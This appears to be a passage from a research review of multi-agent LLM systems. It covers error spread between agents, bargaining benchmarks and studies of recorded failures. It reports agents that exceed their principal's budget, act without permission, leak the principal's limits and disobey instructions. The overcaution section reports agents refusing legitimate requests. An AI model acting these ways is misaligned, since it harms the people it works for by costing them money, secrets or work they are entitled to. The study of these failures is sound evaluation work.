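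The values of δ ranged from 0 to 2.5%. δ plays much the same role as r, the chance that a receiver repairs an error, so agents in these teams rarely repaired errors. A repair rate of 25% would have kept errors rare in a long chain. The formula also implies that an agent is more likely to adopt an error when more colleagues repeat it. If β is 37% and three colleagues repeat the claim, the agent adopts it with a probability of 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, even though all three may have it from the same source.

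However, the researchers had put the claim into an agent's instructions, which it is supposed to follow. In a separate test, they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message without any appeal to authority. It very rarely reached the final result in almost all settings, and the highest rate was 46.7%, for one toolkit on mathematics problems. So how far an error spreads seems to depend a good deal on how authoritative it looks. An honest error can look authoritative too, for instance if the principal's instructions contain the wrong date.

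The amplification factors in this study compare how far an error spreads from a central manager with how far it spreads from an ordinary worker. A claim that started with the manager reached 100% of the agents. One that started with a worker reached 15.9% in the CrewAI toolkit and 9.7% in the LangGraph toolkit, which gives factors of 6.29 and 10.31. The factors are based on how many agents adopted the claim, not on how many results were wrong. They also depend on team size. If a manager's error reaches all ten agents in a team and a worker's error stays with that worker, the factor is ten.

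Xie and colleagues also propose a warning sign for the early growth of an error, βρ > δ, where ρ is calculated from the network of links between the agents. It doesn't work for a chain in which messages only run forwards, because ρ is then zero and the rule predicts no growth, even though the error can still reach the last agent.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger factor, 17.2, for teams whose agents worked separately. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. Each team had about the same computing budget as the single agent. The factor was 7.8 for teams whose agents all talked to one another, 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, and 5.1 for teams that combined these two arrangements.

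The 17.2 is an estimate of how much additional work coordination failures caused, based on the amount of text in the records of the runs. It cannot mean that agents working separately make 17 times as many errors, because the single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks on average. The separate agents failed on 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many. Kim and colleagues report ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3 when they compare failure rates this way.

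The factor of 17.2 also cannot measure errors that pass from one agent to another, because the separate agents exchanged no messages. A program joined their answers. The researchers suggest that a coordinator lowers the factor by catching errors before they reach the final answer. But in their statistical analysis, the factor did not significantly predict team performance once they accounted for other measures of coordination.

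The success rates are more useful for deciding whether to split a task. On financial analysis, where agents can study a company's filings and the news about it separately, a coordinated team succeeded on 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the team's success rate was only 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. In one case, a team used separate agents to look up a recipe, check the available materials and build a wall, while a single agent did all of this in three short steps. Because the budget was fixed, writing messages left the team with less for the task itself, so it could do worse even if every agent understood every message.

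## Simulated bargaining and breaches of the principal's limits

In most simulated bargaining, the agents have their principal's limit in their own instructions, unlike the payment agent in the hall example. The researchers set both sides' limits in advance, so they can compare every agreed price with those limits.

### An early study with nine models

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected the list prices of 100 real cars, electronic devices and homes, had GPT-4o estimate what each item had cost the seller, and used a random sample of 50. They gave the buyer's agent the list price and its budget, and the seller's agent the list price and the cost. They instructed the buyer's agent to get the lowest possible price and reject anything above its budget, and the seller's agent never to sell below cost. Each of nine models bargained in both roles against every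 model, including itself, at five budget levels and for at most 30 rounds.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

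These are shares of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. This lowers the figure for a model such as GPT-4o-mini, which closed relatively few deals and so had fewer chances to overspend. The averages also include two budget levels, at and above the list price, where no model exceeded its budget. All the violations came from the three lower budgets, where the rate works out to 19.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 4.5% for o3.

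Zhu and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 exceeded its budget in over 10% of all cases, but their table gives 6.25%. They don't explain the difference, though the figures would match if the first covered only the three tighter budgets, for which the table implies 10.4%. Newer models have since replaced all nine models, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the kinds of failure are more likely to last.

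### One car at five budgets

A Toyota Camry from the product list shows how the budget levels work. Its list price was $26,995 and its estimated cost was $21,596, exactly 80% of the list price.

| Budget level | Budget | Prices within both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of list price | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| List price | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Midway between cost and list price | $24,295.50 | $21,596 to $24,295.50 |
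| Cost | $21,596 | $21,596 only |
| 80% of cost | $17,276.80 | none |

Suppose the buyer's agent has the middle budget and agrees to pay $25,000. It has exceeded its limit by $704.50, but it has also obtained a 7.4% discount on the list price, so a study that measured only discounts would count this as a modest success.

At the lowest budget, the buyer cannot cover the seller's cost, so the agents should not make a deal. If they agree on $19,000, the buyer overspends by $1,723.20 and the seller loses $2,596, so both agents break their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of negotiations at this budget level.

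With the highest budget, some buyers paid more than the list price, typically after the seller had asked for their budget early in the conversation and they had revealed it. For example, a buyer that reveals a budget of $32,394 and then accepts an asking price of $28,000 stays well within its limit but pays $1,005 more than the price listed on the website. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never paid more than the list price, while the other four models did to some degree.

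It is unclear whether those buyers broke their instructions by naming their budget. Zhu and colleagues report that the buyers were told not to reveal it unless necessary, but the full instructions in the appendix don't contain this rule. They only forbid revealing "internal thoughts or strategy", which a model could reasonably interpret as not covering a budget.

Buyers with generous budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford, which Zhu and colleagues call early settlement. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because a buyer who can spend only 80% of the list price needs a discount of at least 20% to make any permitted deal. The pattern still matters to a principal who gives an agent a high limit for emergencies but expects it to look for a bargain.

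Some negotiations went on until the software stopped them after 30 rounds. This deadlock was most common when weaker models, especially Qwen2.5-7B, acted as buyers with low budgets. The buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, when it should have walked away.

### Finding the deal in the conversation

The agents in this study had no dedicated action for accepting an offer. Instead, GPT-4o read each round and judged whether the buyer had accepted the offer, rejected it or wanted to continue, and a separate call to GPT-4o extracted the current price. Once GPT-4o judged that the buyer had accepted, the negotiation ended and the software recorded the extracted price as the deal price.

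A misreading by GPT-4o could therefore enter the results unnoticed. Suppose the buyer with $24,295.50 to spend answers an offer of $25,000 with "I'll take it at 24,000". The judge might mistake this counter-offer for acceptance. Because the printed instructions have the price reader look only at the seller's message, the software would then record a price of $25,000 and count a limit violation that no agent committed.

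The opposite error is at least as worrying. Under the same instructions, the price reader must ignore extras such as warranties and accessories. If it treated the hall's "500 plus the usual charges" the same way, it would record 500 euros, and the agent that had committed its principal to 620 would appear to have kept to its budget. So the study is least able to detect the kind of violation that an interpretation failure would cause. Zhu and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-4o's judgements with those of human readers. Since most of the models exceeded their budgets in less than 3% of negotiations, even a small error rate in the judge could change how the models rank.

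Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, reduced this problem by having agents accept offers in a separate field. They still used a model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract the agreed terms from the conversation. To check the extractions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 300 of the conversations. The two models agreed in all 300 on whether there was a deal. In the 276 confirmed deals, they agreed on the quantity every time and on the payment in all but one.

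In that one contract, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini entered a price per unit where the form asked for the total payment. A search of all the data found four such contracts, which Liang and Xu corrected. Four errors among thousands of deals hardly affect the averages, but a buyer and a seller who read that field differently could disagree about the price by a factor of 40 or 80. The check also shows only that two outside readers extract the same terms, so the buyer and the seller could still have understood the contract differently.

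### A limit stated as one number

A researcher can avoid judging free text by replacing one of the agents with a program. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with the TERMS-Bench benchmark in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. Fixed rules set the program's prices and when it accepts or walks away, and GPT-5.2 only puts each decision into words. The tested agent also writes messages, but it makes, accepts or rejects offers in a structured form. Every model plays the same 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them no price suits both sides.

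The benchmark records a critical violation when an agent proposes a price outside the permitted range, goes beyond its own limit or attempts an invalid action. Because the measure combines the three, it doesn't show how often agents broke the principal's limit specifically. Seven of the 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no critical violations, and the highest rates were 1.50% for Grok 4.20 and 2.06% for Qwen3.6-Plus. When no price suited both sides, Qwen3.6-Plus made one impermissible deal in 600 negotiations, and the other 12 models made none.

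These models differ much more in how well they bargain. Excluding GPT-4o-mini, the models reached a deal in 95% to 99.9% of the negotiations in which one was possible. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the available gain each agent won. If a hall would accept 400 euros and the buyer would pay 500, the available gain is 100 euros, and a buyer that pays 440 wins 60% of it. Claude Opus 4.6 won 69%, GPT-5.5 won 61%, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro won 52%, although it had the highest deal rate.

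All 13 models did worse when the program's messages gave genuine hints about its attitude than when the messages hid it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly wording led agents to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their strategy. A format can't fix this language problem, since the prices were in structured fields throughout. The loss was small, at most 6.3% of the available gain.

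### Limits that need a calculation

The limit in TERMS-Bench is a single number, and checking it takes one comparison. Liang and Xu studied contracts in which the agents have to work out for themselves whether a deal loses money. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60 and can't use unsold stock. The two negotiate a quantity q and a total payment T. The seller's profit is T − 30q, and the buyer's expected profit is

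60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

D is the demand, so min(D, q) is the number of units the buyer will sell. E is the average over all possible levels of demand. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40.

Suppose demand averages 80 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the seller offers 80 units for $4,700. A buyer that multiplies 80 by the $60 selling price expects revenue of $4,800 and a profit of $100. But the buyer will sell fewer than 80 units when demand is lower, and can't sell more than 80 when demand is higher. On average, it will sell about 76 units for $4,561 and lose $139.

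In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated against themselves, 2,160 times in all. The instructions told both agents to reject any deal that would lose them money. The models nevertheless differed enormously:

- The three most capable models (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max) never made a loss-making deal, and the middle group did so in 0.6% of deals.
- In the weakest group, 19.2% of deals lost money for one side. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

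Gemini-2.5-Flash is the only model in its group of three that can reason before it answers. The other two are also the oldest models in the study, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue. In the other 29, the seller charged less than its costs, which is easier to check.

Several of these tests include GPT-4o-mini, so we can compare how it handled different kinds of limit. Besides its main test, TERMS-Bench has a version in which the agent trades goods and its profit depends on resale value, costs and quantity.

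| Test | What the agent had to check | Result for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One stated budget | Above budget in 0.36% of negotiations |
| Zhang and colleagues, main test | One stated price limit | No violations in 1,800 negotiations |
| Zhang and colleagues, trading version | Profit after several costs | 32.6% of deals lost money |
| Liang and Xu | Profit from uncertain sales | 36.2% of deals lost money |

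The tests differ in other ways and count different things, but the jump from under 1% to about a third is large enough to take seriously. A model that always obeys a stated limit may still breach one that it has to calculate. The hall's offer requires such a calculation, because the buying agent has to find the charges and add them to 500 before it can compare the total with its limit. A current model can easily do the addition once it has both numbers.

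Liang and Xu also compared the agents with the game's equilibrium, the result if both sides bargained perfectly rationally and drew the right conclusions from each other's offers. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. To account for the delay, they multiplied each side's profit by a patience factor once for each round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 0.9², or 81%, of the same deal in the first.

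The agents' deals contained 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit before this adjustment and 66.2% after it. Liang and Xu acknowledge that the second figure is a stress test, because a round between two models takes seconds. The most capable models took the most rounds, 3.25 compared with 2.75 for the weakest, but they also made better contracts. This delay has little in common with the deadlocks in the earlier study.

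### Permission, changed limits and secrets

A principal's mandate usually contains more than a maximum price. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark built around three features that simpler tests leave out. The agent needs permission for some steps, the principal may change the limit during the negotiation, and the agent can appeal to a higher level when an institution refuses to change its position. The situations include refunds, hospital bills, rents and private sales. Programs play both the principal and the counterparty, so nobody has to read the conversation to judge the result.

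Applied to the hall, the mandate might let the agent accept any total up to 450 euros, require it to ask the principal between 450 and 500, and forbid anything above 500. Liu counts each of the following as a breach:

- The agent accepts terms worse than the principal's current limit.
- It accepts terms in the middle band, or shares a protected document, without permission.
- It reveals the limit, private facts or weaknesses such as a deadline.

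A run counts as a faithful success only if it has no breach and ends in the right outcome, which is no deal in 10% of scenarios.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 scenarios. Faithful success ranged from 6% for Nemotron-3.5-30B and Qwen3.5-2B to 75% for Gemma-4-26B. A simple rule-based agent, written with some knowledge of how the scenarios were made, reached 92%, so most scenarios were solvable.

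Of the 13,755 deals the models made, 48% involved at least one breach, though not always of the price limit. Depending on the model, agents accepted terms worse than the current limit in 1% to 26% of runs, and only the two smallest Qwen models exceeded 6%. Agents acted without the required permission in 2% to 23% of runs and told the counterparty their limit in 2% to 80%. Every model except the smallest Qwen revealed the limit more often than it broke it.

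In one example, Gemma-4-26B, the best performer, acted for a customer whose internet provider had offered her a $140 credit. The agent replied that she would settle for $165, but would complain to the authorities without an agreement "at or above $145". The provider then paid $145, which was within the agent's instructions on price but was the least the customer was willing to take.

The size of such losses depends on the program that plays the counterparty. Once the limit is revealed, this program offers exactly that amount and never changes its offer. In one version of the test, Liu added a sentence revealing the limit to the agent's first message. Among negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without this sentence, and in which the agent hadn't already revealed the limit, the agent lost 30% to 32% of the available gain because of the addition. Losses may be smaller when a language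 model plays the counterparty. Liu cites *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which found that language models often fail to exploit the other side's limit even when they have it.

The results for changed limits are more relevant to misunderstanding. In 30% of situations, the principal tightened the limit at the third turn. Of the deals made afterwards, 15% broke the new limit, including 13% that would have been acceptable under the old one. Most of the agents that broke the new limit therefore behaved as if the first instruction still applied, much like the models that kept their early guesses in long conversations. Another possible explanation is that offers fell between the two limits more often than below both.

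When an institution falsely claimed that its offer was final, agents appealed in only 56% of cases. Some other scenarios involve false urgency or instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages, which are attacks rather than honest errors. But average faithful success was only 38% even when the counterparty used no such tactics. Liu switched off extended reasoning in the models that allowed it and tested none of the leading commercial systems. Reasoning models differed greatly from the others in Liang and Xu's study, so the failure rates in Liu's tests may be much higher than those of a current commercial agent.

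### Agents that refuse too much

An agent can also harm its principal by being too careful. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested agents for excessive caution, as well as for leaks and concessions, using PrincipalBench, whose public version has 75 items. In most items, a counterparty tries to get information or concessions from the agent. In others, the principal asks for something harmless, such as a summary of her own notes, and the agent can fail only by refusing. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that makes calls for customers.

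The test counts six kinds of failure by an agent: revealing a secret, giving in under pressure, hinting that its principal is desperate, putting a secret into a document, betraying a third party's confidence, and refusing a legitimate request. A program searches the conversation for the secrets, and two language models judge the rest.

Of 13 models, nine failed in at most 19.5% of runs, three failed in 53.6% to 75.3%, and GLM-4.6 fell in between. The three worst refused or failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67% of runs and leaked information in 3%, compared with 14% and 12% for the nine best. A benchmark that measured only leaks would have ranked the two groups in the opposite order. The groups don't divide by company, since Qwen3-32B was among the nine best and Qwen3.5-27B among the three worst. On items written later, GPT-5 failed in 93% of runs.

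Such high rates from a capable model raise the question of how the judges recognised a legitimate request. Li and Shi report perfect agreement between three judges on 60 conversations, but they had chosen only conversations with a clear result, so this is little evidence that the judges would agree on borderline cases.

Li and Shi's worked example includes a borderline case. The owner of a used car tells her agent that the minimum she would accept is $12,000 and that it should walk away below $11,500. A buyer offers $11,500, the agent says that this works, and Li and Shi mark the reply as a breach of her limit. The offer is below her minimum but not below the price at which she told the agent to walk away, and she never explained what it should do between the two. A careful human agent would ask her. If the agent took $11,500 to be the real limit, it misinterpreted her instruction, which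 is a different failure from giving in to pressure.

Refusals also complicate the use of stricter instructions, because an agent can avoid a bad deal by making no deal at all. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B the rules that Li and Shi had written to make agents more loyal, breaches became less frequent, but deals fell from 59% of runs to 26%, and faithful success fell by seven percentage points.

### The first offer to arrive

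Most of these experiments give the agent one counterparty, whereas a real buyer can usually choose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulates a whole market, with agents for customers and agents for competing businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, asks them questions in ordinary language, receives formal order proposals and pays for one. Because proposal and payment are separate steps, the software can detect exactly when a purchase has happened.

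Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers only when the search function worked ideally, and results became much worse as the market grew.

If three halls receive the same enquiry, an agent with this bias will probably book the one whose software answers fastest, even if a cheaper hall answers a second later. The data would show no breach of the principal's limits, and every message might be clear. This resembles early settlement, where the agent stops looking once it has an offer it is allowed to accept. The advantage of answering first may differ in size in a real market, because the data are synthetic and everyone in this market is an agent. The bias is easy to test for by presenting the same offers in a different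 order.

### Misunderstanding, weak bargaining and disobedience

Suppose again that the buyer of the Camry has $24,295.50 to spend and its agent agrees to pay $25,000. The agent may have misunderstood the offer, thinking the dealer would take $1,000 off for the old car. It may have compared the two numbers wrongly. Or it may have understood both the offer and its limit and disobeyed. The recorded price is $25,000 in each case. Weak bargaining is even harder to detect, because an agent that pays $24,200 has respected its limit, and only someone who knows what the dealer would have accepted can tell whether it paid too much.

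Liang and Xu treat miscalculation, a failed check and disobedience as equivalent for practical purposes, since each leaves the firm with a contract it had told the agent to reject. That is right for a firm deciding whether to check prices before it signs, but a developer who wants to reduce the errors has to distinguish the causes because each needs a different remedy.

TERMS-Bench makes some progress with weak bargaining. Zhang and colleagues compare an agent's average gain U under three conditions with the gain U* of a computed near-ideal strategy. In the base condition, the agent has to infer the counterparty's hidden limit, urgency and attitude. In the posterior condition, it receives the best estimate that the evidence allows, and in the revealed condition, it receives the true values. The total shortfall then has three parts:

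U* − U(base) = [U(posterior) − U(base)] + [U(revealed) − U(posterior)] + [U* − U(revealed)]

The first bracket is the loss from poor inference, the second is the loss from unavoidable uncertainty, and the third is the loss from using correct information badly. The third loss made up 98% of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall, so the model bargained badly even with full information. Claude Opus 4.7's shortfall came mainly from uncertainty, and better estimates of the counterparty's position barely helped it.

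How well an agent bargains also depends on its opponent. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself in Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer took 91% of the profit. When it sold to GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro, it kept only 27%. Qwen3-Max makes far fewer loss-making deals than the weakest models, so its poor results as a seller come from conceding too much within its limits. More capable agents also got better prices in Anthropic's Project Deal, a market for real goods, but Qwen3-Max's results show that a generally capable model can still bargain poorly.

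To identify misunderstandings, a researcher would need a record of what each side thought it was agreeing to. The researcher could pause the software just before a deal takes effect and ask each agent, in a separate call, for the total price, what it includes and the agent's own limit. If the Camry buyer answers "$24,000 after the trade-in" and the dealer "$25,000", they have misunderstood each other. If both answer "$25,000" and the buyer correctly states a lower limit, the buyer either compared the two figures wrongly or disregarded the limit. This would extend the separate calls of Yang and colleagues to bargaining. It would have the same weakness, since an agent may read the conversation differently when asked about it.

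One measure in Liu's benchmark comes close to this by counting how often an agent asks the principal to approve an amount that the counterparty hasn't offered. This happened in 27% of runs with gpt-oss-20b and at most 7% with each of the other models. Some of these agents had misreported an offer, while others wanted approval for their own proposal. The rate is therefore an upper bound on errors in reporting offers, at least for runs in which the agent asked for approval.

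The researchers wrote the mandates in all these tests, mostly as exact amounts. Other people's instructions are less precise and vary from person to person. Liang and Xu cite a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which different people wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all used the same model. The results varied with who wrote the instructions, and the agents amplified some of the differences between people. Liang and Xu also cite a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for more than 180,000 negotiations, and the strategy in the instructions was a main driver of the results. If a principal tells an agent to pay "around 24,000, a bit more if it's a good one", a program can't determine whether the agent breached the limit, but the principal may still be unhappy with a price of $25,000.

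## Studies of recorded failures in multi-agent systems

In simulated bargaining, researchers decide in advance what counts as a breach. Researchers can instead collect traces of past runs, label whatever went wrong in each one, and count the labels. This can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, but the counts depend heavily on which traces they collect and which labels they use.

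Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the failure labels in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by reading 150 traces. They then applied these labels to 1,642 traces from seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents play the staff of a software company. These numbers come from the paper's October 2025 version; an earlier version covered over 200 tasks.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which three, five or seven agents typically answered the same question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and revised their own, usually for at most five rounds. The questions came from standard collections in finance, medicine, ethics, programming and other fields. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers labelled the 3,211 of these that lasted more than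 one round.

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, used developers' reports instead of traces. They collected 22,848 closed issues (posts in which someone describes a problem or asks for a change) from 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After filtering, 944 issues concerned several agents working together.

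| | Cemri and colleagues | Pitre and colleagues | Rehman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,642 runs | 3,211 failed debates | 944 issues |
| Labels per case | Several | Several | One |
| Labeller | OpenAI's o1, using labels that people had developed | GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini | People, after DeepSeek-R1 had filtered the issues |
| Closest category | Misalignment between agents | Communication | Communication |
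| Size of that category | 32.3% of labels | 14.2% of debates | 2.6% of issues |

### What the communication categories contain

Cemri and colleagues distinguish 14 kinds of failure, six of which make up misalignment between agents.

| Kind of failure | Share of all labels |
|---|---|
| An agent's action contradicts its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent drifts away from its task | 7.4% |
| An agent goes ahead without asking about something unclear | 6.8% |
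| An agent restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| An agent doesn't pass on information | 0.8% |

The largest of these is hardly a failure of communication. If a buying agent reasons that it should ask for the total price and then accepts the offer without asking, it has contradicted itself, whatever the hall's agent wrote. Only the failures to ask, to take in information and to pass it on clearly concern what one agent conveys to another, and together they make up 9.5% of labels. But the category probably misses some misreadings. Another 11.8% of labels mark agents that disobeyed their task instructions, and an agent may disobey an instruction because it misread it.

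*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the same percentage for each kind of failure, but presents them as rates from its own runs. Two separate collections would be very unlikely to match that closely, so its figures don't confirm the earlier ones.

Rehman and colleagues' communication category is much narrower. It contains about 25 issues, including 12 message format errors and six connection failures. They classify 62 problems with coordination and handoffs as orchestration issues, and 42 cases of lost context as memory issues. Adding these two groups to communication would raise the category's share of issues from 2.6% to about 14%.

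They also identified 540 causes, of which 37 (6.9%) were communication problems. In one case, the software labelled agents' replies as user input, so other agents misinterpreted them. Luo and Laban removed a similar source of confusion by changing the labels in their experiment with paired agents.

Misreadings in the debates fall under three labels. Agents misunderstood the question in 351 debates, interpreted the task differently from one another in 98, and misread the output of a tool or a piece of evidence in 14. A debate can have several labels, so between 351 and 463 debates (11% to 14% of the total) contained at least one of these errors. The figure of 14 is probably too low, because some agents under another label may also have misread what they found. That label applies to 715 debates in which agents failed to find evidence or connected it to the wrong person, relation or step of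 the question.

### Mistakes in debates that end well

Pitre and colleagues found that 94.9% of failed debates included a failure to recover and 83.4% included a faulty consensus. A failure to recover means that the group doesn't reach or keep the better answer after an error, a disagreement or a chance to correct something. A faulty consensus means, for example, that the agents agree too early without checking the answer, or keep switching between answers.

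The 94.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because a group that makes an error in a debate and ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The researchers also told the labelling model to prefer reusable labels and gave it examples including "premature consensus" and "failed recovery", which may have made both labels more frequent.

They therefore had a model label 500 successful debates too. Of these, 91.2% contained at least one error, and the average was 2.4 errors per debate. The comparison below covers the same six question sets for both groups and leaves out programming.

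| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Communication | 35% | 18% |

Faulty reasoning and misused evidence were equally common in failed and successful debates. Pitre and colleagues conclude that agents make mistakes either way, and that the result depends on whether they recover. That is plausible, but the labelling instructions differed. The model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed and had to explain why, while the model that labelled the successful ones wasn't told the outcome. This probably explains the odd result in the last row. Pitre and colleagues think the blind labelling picked up minor communication problems that the other procedure left out, and they interpret only large differences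 between the groups.

Even the large gaps may come largely from the labelling. In another part of the study, a model labelled 304 debates without knowing their outcomes. Each debate with a right answer was paired with one that gave a wrong answer to the same question. The model labelled 134 debates as having premature consensus and 136 as having an unresolved disagreement, and both errors were almost equally common in debates with right and wrong answers. In the earlier comparison, premature consensus had appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones. Both the labelling and the choice of questions had changed, so it is hard to say how much of the original gap came from the labeller knowing the outcome and how much from harder questions.

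The recorded answers are better evidence of recovery because nobody has to interpret the messages. The group ended with the right answer in 34% of cases when most agents began with a wrong one, and in 91% when most began with the right one. Larger teams were hardly better at recovering, and they more often overruled a minority that had been right from the start (11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven).

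A repair rate of 34% would keep errors fairly rare even in a long chain, but agents in a debate can all reread the question. Misread questions and conflicting interpretations were among the easier errors for them to correct. The payment agent in the hall example has only the handoff, so it is probably much less likely to repair an error.

### Warnings one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues used the 304 paired debates to test whether a program can predict an error one round before it begins. Their monitor is a random forest, a statistical model that combines many simple decision trees. It uses 40 measures, such as how many agents have changed their answer and how confident they claim to be, but not the text of the messages.

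| Error | Share of warnings that were right | Share of errors it caught in advance | Debates classified correctly | The same if it never warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Unresolved disagreement | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| No recovery after an agent gave no answer | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

For premature consensus, these rates amount to about 92 errors caught and about 62 false alarms. Only cruder rules caught nearly all errors, although the paper's introduction describes the monitors as having "very high recall" (the share of errors caught). A rule that gave a warning whenever the agents disagreed caught 97% of the cases of premature consensus, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms. The language model GPT-4.1-mini read the debates and predicted this error little better than chance.

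The monitor did best on the third error, which is also the easiest to predict. A rule that triggers a warning whenever an agent gives no answer caught 92% of these cases, and 74% of its warnings were correct.

The errors were about as common in debates that ended with the right answer, so a correct warning is weak evidence that the final answer will be wrong. Pitre and colleagues also didn't test whether acting on a warning improves the answers. A similar monitor would help little in the hall example, because the two agents never give different answers for it to count.

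### Why the figures differ so much

The difference comes partly from the kind of system. Agents in a debate work on the same question and try to agree, so they can form a wrong majority or give up a right answer under pressure. In a workflow, each agent does a different part of the job, so no majority can form, and a lost condition or a badly timed handoff matters more.

The share of failures with a given cause can also vary widely between tasks, even when the system and model stay the same. *MASLab* (2025) examined failures of AgentVerse, a multi-agent system that first has to list its team of agents in a fixed format. With one small model, format errors accounted for about 22% of failures on a set of difficult science questions and 57% on mathematics problems. The researchers chose this example because it was an outlier.

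Developers' reports leave out another large group of failures, because a failure is reported only if somebody notices it, blames the software and writes it up. A malformed message often stops the program, so a developer sees it at once. But if the buying agent misunderstands "the usual charges", the software keeps running normally, and the principal who gets the bill is unlikely to post about it on GitHub. The 944 issues also include many that aren't failures, since 13.2% ask for new features and 2.8% concern documentation.

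The number of labels recorded per case can greatly change the reported share of each type of error. Suppose each of 100 failed runs contains three errors, one of them in communication. Communication errors then make up a third of the labels but appear in every run. If researchers record only the first error in each run, and the communication error is never first, its share is zero. Cemri and colleagues report shares of labels, Pitre and colleagues report shares of debates, and Rehman and colleagues recorded only the first problem in each issue. Their percentages therefore aren't comparable, even where the categories have similar names.

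The labellers also disagree with one another. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The human annotators reached 0.88, and o1 reached 0.77. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, these values correspond to agreement in 94% and 88.5% of cases. This agreement is high enough to trust the broad ranking of the failures, but small categories need more care. If 1% of runs contain a certain error, and a model finds them all but also wrongly marks 2% of the other runs, about two thirds of the runs it marks are false alarms.

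Pitre and colleagues checked their automatic labels against 200 debates, each labelled by three people. The automatic labels had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1, of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones. This is reassuring for common labels but less so for rare ones. The whole collection has only 14 cases of misread tool output, so a sample of 200 would contain about one.

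Using a model to filter the GitHub issues may have removed many relevant ones. In a trial on 500 random issues, people judged 102 to be relevant, and DeepSeek-R1 missed 20 of those, mainly because they didn't mention multiple agents explicitly. For the full collection, a person reviewed only the issues the model had selected. The trial also suggests that about 4,700 of the 22,848 issues were relevant, five times the 944 in the final selection. Either the final selection was much stricter than the trial or the trial sample was unusual, but it isn't clear which.

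### What the counts leave open

Researchers can't work out how often an error occurs from the share of failures it causes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings and 200 go wrong, 40 of them because of a misread message. Misreadings cause 20% of the failures. If a developer then prevents half of the other failures, 120 remain and misreadings cause a third of them, although the agent misreads messages as often as before. To estimate how often misreadings occur, researchers would need a representative sample of all runs, including the successful ones.

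None of the three collections is such a sample. Almost half of the 7,300 debates ended with a wrong answer, but that share depends on the questions the researchers chose, since accuracy ranged from 5% on some programming tasks to 78% on questions for which the agents had supporting documents. The projects on GitHub don't record how many people use them or how many runs went well.

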